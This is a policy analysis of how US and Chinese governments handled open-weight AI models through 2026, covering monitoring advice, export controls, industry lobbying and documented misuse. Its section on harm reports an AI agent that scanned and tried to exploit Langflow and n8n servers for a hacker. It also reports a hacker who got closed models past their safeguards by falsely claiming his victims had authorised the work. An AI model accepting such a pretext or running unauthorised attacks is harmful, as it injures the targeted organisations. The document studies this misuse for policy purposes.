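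The controls also apply regardless of test results. They would slow a Chinese model for diagnosing diseases as much as one for breaking into networks, and Commerce could have adopted them on competitive grounds even if CAISI had never tested K3. None of the accounts of the rule or the listings connects them to the July 23 assessment.

Defenders also use open-weight models, which is a reason for some caution about slowing these models down. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had used open-weight models to fend off the July attack by OpenAI's models. No agency published a comparison of such benefits with the risks of K3.

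### China's own controls

By the autumn, China's own government was the one most likely to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. According to CNAS, Reuters had reported in early July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after that report, and one day after K3 came out, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

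Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of a model as capable as K3. The Jamestown Foundation thinks allowing it made strategic sense, because Beijing supports open weights partly as a hedge against American controls on computing power.

On October 16 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of their list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. It would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. It would also ban the export of AI tools that generate malicious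 code and restrict the export of those that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a model that runs on its own computers, while publishing the same model's weights might break the rules. The American framework of August does the reverse. Beijing's draft makes more sense for weights, since nobody can recall them once they are published, though its motive seems to be mostly to keep valuable technology at home.

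In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The shift was uncertain because the list was still a draft, and the Chinese experts quoted in Global Times said it would not impede international exchange. Chinese developers were also still publishing models. GLM-5.3 was available to download when the draft came out, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

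Beijing will also have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. CNAS warned in July that Beijing would get some of these decisions wrong without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that a dangerous open model published by mistake would spread around the world. If Beijing adopts strict controls, more of the strongest new open-weight models will probably come from companies such as Amazon and Mistral, which American officials can approach more easily than Moonshot.

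## What the record shows about waiting for evidence

In the 28 months after the NTIA published its advice, the federal government did not stop anyone from publishing an AI model's weights. The NTIA had recommended this restraint on the understanding that officials would monitor open-weight models. Some people think restraint was right even without monitoring, while others think it made sense only if someone had a duty to monitor. A few think the question hardly matters, because no American policy could have stopped the Chinese releases.

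### The case for restraint

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favors an open internet, welcomed the NTIA's report in July 2024. Its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, said that many of the reasons people gave for restricting weights were "not supported by concrete evidence" and that restrictions would sacrifice significant benefits, including research into bias in AI systems. He also praised the report's plan to expand the government's capacity to monitor and respond, because he thought rules for a fast-changing technology need to be flexible.

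On July 24, 2026, the day after CAISI and the UK AISI released their results for Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and groups published the broadest later defense of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open weights let organizations keep control of their data, avoid depending on one supplier and build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

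The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They wanted rigorous testing and kept Garcia's case for restraint, but left out the government monitoring of open-weight models that had accompanied it. They also did not ask the government to decide in advance what would be too dangerous. Their standard of demonstrated harm conflicts with the NTIA's reliance on leading indicators.

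The list of signatories grew quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at first. Constantin pointed out that these sellers of closed models would gain the most from a crackdown, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Xinhua's report on the same day's events, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), lists OpenAI among 32 signatories. By July 27, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). A later version on Microsoft's website has about 270 names, including Google and Amazon but still not Anthropic.

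Some interests appear on the list more than once. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, noted that two signatories, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, led the founding of a third, a lobbying group called the American Innovators Network. Many signatories sell chips, computing power or products built on open models. The list's length therefore shows how many businesses depend on open models, not whether the models are safe.

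### The benefits, and the race with China

Many people find open-weight models useful. The USCC, which advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, reported in *Two Loops* (March 2026) that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* puts the capabilities of Chinese models at about 90% of an American model's, for a fraction of the cost. Harry Godfrey, who runs a trade group for nearly 200 startups, said a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

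But much of this benefit comes from Chinese models, and an American limit on publishing weights would not have stopped Alibaba from publishing Qwen. Only a ban on using foreign models would have threatened that part of the benefit. Qwen's popularity is a good argument against such a ban, but a weaker one for leaving American developers unrestricted.

The record also complicates the claim that restrictions would have handed the field to China. The industry signatories warn against driving innovation overseas, though they never mention China. The United States did not restrict open weights, yet Chinese companies became the leading publishers of them. By September 2026, Williams (2026) thought the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative (*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*). Restrictions would probably have made the American position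 worse, but the freedom to publish was not enough to keep the lead because the strongest American developers chose to keep their best models closed.

### Documented harm in 2025 and 2026

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a hacker in Zhuhai, China, connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands. The hacker controlled the agent through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and tried a published attack. One server had a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack.

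The agent then surveyed ten families of software and chose n8n, a more widely used program for automating office work. It sampled roughly 100 of about 25,000 installations in China, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that visitors could open without logging in. The agent checked more than 50 other installations but found no such form, and it did not break into any system.

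The hacker did all the confirmed damage by hand, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the automated attacks failed only narrowly, because they would have worked on targets with weaker default settings. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, but it also signed the industry letter, so not all of its interests favor raising alarm about open models.

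The case is weak evidence against open weights in particular, because the hacker used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have watched for abuse and closed the account. OpenAI did that with an account it linked to the same campaign.

A second hacker did more damage with closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an OALABS Research investigation of this hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa who evaded the models' safeguards by claiming that his victims had authorized the work.

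| | Hacker in Zhuhai | Hacker in Addis Ababa |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | DeepSeek (open-weight, used through the developer's service) | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) |
| Role of the AI | Ran whole attack attempts by itself | Partly automated the attacks |
| Confirmed damage | None from the automated attacks | At least 14 companies hacked |
| Closed models' safeguards | OpenAI's refused requests and led to a disabled account | Flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions |

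Uren thinks the second hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That is plausible but still a prediction. Two cases are also too few to show which kind of model criminals use more.

Researchers learned of both campaigns because the hackers were careless. In Zhuhai, the AI agent started a file server that exposed the hacker's entire home directory. In Addis Ababa, the hacker worked and edited his résumé on a compromised machine, and OALABS obtained a copy of his files. A careful hacker running a downloaded model at home would leave much less evidence, so published cases probably undercount the misuse that only open weights make possible.

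*China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports harm on a larger scale, with state-affiliated groups more than doubling their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malicious software. The timing alone does not show how much of the increase AI caused. Hackers working for the Chinese state could presumably get a Chinese company's model even if the company had not published the weights, so the marginal risk from publication would be small.

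None of this shows that open-weight models have caused more harm through hacking than closed ones. The best evidence of added harm is still what the NTIA found in 2024 about sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. But the government's published work could not have revealed much misuse, because CAISI counted downloads and did not report how people used the models. People who defend restraint by citing the lack of evidence are relying partly on a gap in the data that the NTIA's program was supposed to fill.

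### Whether openness helps defenders more

The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. Huxiu's commentator objected that programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Open weights do allow testing, which is valuable but different from reading code. The comparison also fails for repairs, because a software patch protects everyone who installs it, while a safeguard added to one copy of a model does not change an attacker's copy.

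Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Broad access did help Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to fend off the July attack. But defenders with their own copy of GLM-5.3 would have gained little against its Firefox attacks, because their problem was the time it takes to distribute a patch.

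### The case for a duty to watch

Unlike the signatories, who favored a hands-off approach, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed, before release. He did not want a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever advocated banning open weights. Anthropic sells closed models and might gain if testing delayed its open-weight competitors, though the rule would also apply to Anthropic.

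Egan, Michaels and Withers had already made the fullest argument for preparing in advance in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report on AI risks in general. They accepted that policy should follow evidence, and that most early rules would have to rely on projections. But they wrote that for many risks a wait-and-see approach would be "woefully inadequate", because effective protections take time to develop. They also warned that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned people against nuclear power.

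They proposed writing contingency plans for particular risks so that officials could act quickly. This was the closest they came to proposing fixed thresholds for open weights, which were not among their main recommendations. The table compares several of their proposals with what followed.

| Proposal in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks | The NSA's director decides which models are covered frontier models, and the June order never mentions CAISI |
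| Give CAISI enough money | $10 million in fiscal 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 |
| Plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary testing proves inadequate | No public plan |
| Create a working group led by OSTP and the National Security Council | A task force led by the director of national intelligence, since October |
| Write contingency plans for particular risks | None public |

The two main tests of the government's readiness came in 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, officials took until August to agree on a process for reviewing such models, but Anthropic controlled access in the meantime. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights only four days after the test results, which left officials too little time to start deciding what would count as dangerous. Egan and her co-authors had predicted this kind of problem, although a plan would not have given the government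 control of Moonshot's weights.

A stronger version of their argument is that waiting without thresholds or a responsible agency becomes permission by default. That fits 2025 well, since the AI Action Plan left release decisions to developers and did not specify what test result would change this.

Waiting for evidence describes 2026 less well. By August officials had a process for finding models with dangerous hacking abilities and, according to several news reports, they excluded open-weight models from it. That was a decision to permit releases, and they made it before knowing how capable those models would become. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests they may have done so because anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a safety review ineffective. That would be a good reason not to review the safeguards, but the June order told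 officials to measure what models can do, and that information stays useful after the safeguards are gone.

### Whether an American threshold could have worked

A more basic objection is that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so no American threshold could have kept them off the internet. Uren comes closest to this view, though he does not discuss the NTIA. In June 2026 he argued that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everybody has a model like Mythos on their desk. One of his examples was Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from late January. Independent evaluators had found that it was competitive with closed models no more than about two months old on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

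Uren is right about what Washington could prevent, since an American limit on publication would not have stopped K3 or GLM-5.3. But many of the responses the NTIA suggested, such as better email filters, work regardless of which country a model comes from.

China's government can stop these releases, and it may be preparing to. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing is moving toward a tiered system that would allow free release of basic capabilities, require security review for frontier ones and limit the most sensitive to domestic use. American test results could then be useful to Beijing too, if the two governments were willing to share them.

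The main reply to Uren is that monitoring still buys time for defense, and his own advice depends on it. A hospital that has to choose which systems to fix first needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Officials and companies did use some warnings this way:

- Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led to the June order, which included measures to speed up patching and protect small institutions.
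- In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. They urged organizations to prepare.
- OpenAI announced Patch the Planet the same week, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve the security of open-source software.

This is decent evidence that warnings about AI in general prompted defensive work, although it does not show how many organizations became safer. There is much less evidence that warnings based on tests of open-weight models had the same effect. For example, the government does not seem to have issued specific advice to small businesses after the K3 assessment.

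In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued the best-known federal warning about the companies behind these models. In the joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two others of copying American models and recommended ways to reduce the impact of the copying. Those measures protect American AI companies and may slow the next Chinese model, but they do not help a small business defend itself against K3.

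### The change of president

The most obvious explanation for what happened to the NTIA's program is that Trump replaced Biden six months after the agency published its advice. Without that change, the Commerce Department would probably have finished its rule on quarterly reports, and the government would have had regular notice of large training runs, judging by how far the rule had progressed and by Bullock's forecast that the department would adopt it.

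The rest of the program seems less likely to have followed. In the 174 days between the NTIA's report and the inauguration, Biden's officials are not known to have set a threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models or appointed an agency to maintain the portfolio of risks. In their last week they exempted published weights from a new export control. Trump's administration kept testing models and, in June 2026, ordered a threshold based on a model's capabilities, though only for hacking. The change of president therefore explains the loss of mandatory reporting better than it explains the missing thresholds.

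### Advice that nobody had to follow

The monitoring program had no legal basis of its own. Biden ordered a report, and the NTIA delivered one. To build the program, the president or Congress would have had to choose an agency, provide the money and set a deadline.

Deadlines seem to have mattered. On the day the NTIA published its report, Public Knowledge noted that officials had met all of the order's 270-day deadlines. Trump's officials said they had met the 60-day deadline for the 2026 testing framework. The NTIA's recommendations had no deadline or lead agency, and much of the program never appeared. But presidents tend to set deadlines for work they already want done, so the deadlines may only reflect their commitment.

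Congress could have made the program harder to abandon by putting it into law, but a law would not have guaranteed that the work was done, as Commerce's refusal to enforce the Biden administration's export rule shows. CAISI survived without a statute because the new administration found it useful. A statute would probably have forced officials to abandon the program openly or explain to Congress why they were not carrying it out, though this too is an inference.

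Funding was also an obstacle. Egan and colleagues thought many of the Action Plan's initiatives still needed additional legal authority, detailed rules and dedicated funding. CAISI, with $10 million a year, could not have run the NTIA's whole program even if a law had required it to.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so R1 can't explain the revocation or the loss of mandatory reporting. It better explains what the administration did next.

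*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says R1 made policymakers more worried about misuse, and cites tests by the research organization MITRE in which R1 scored over 90% on knowledge of offensive hacking. R1 also showed that a Chinese company could win users around the world by giving away a strong model. By July 2025 the White House was describing American open models as a geostrategic asset, and CAISI's first published evaluation was of DeepSeek.

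The competitive concern seems to have had more influence on the 2026 exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI and making it "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Tech Brew wrote that the exemption was probably meant to encourage American companies to publish more models. If so, officials had a reason to avoid thresholds, because any threshold might one day apply to an American model they wanted the world to adopt.

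Without R1, CAISI might have evaluated a different model first, and the White House might have taken longer to see open weights as part of its competition with China. The delay would probably have been short, since most Chinese labs publish their weights and another strong release could have had the same effect. Trump would still have revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and no agency would have been in charge of the NTIA's program.
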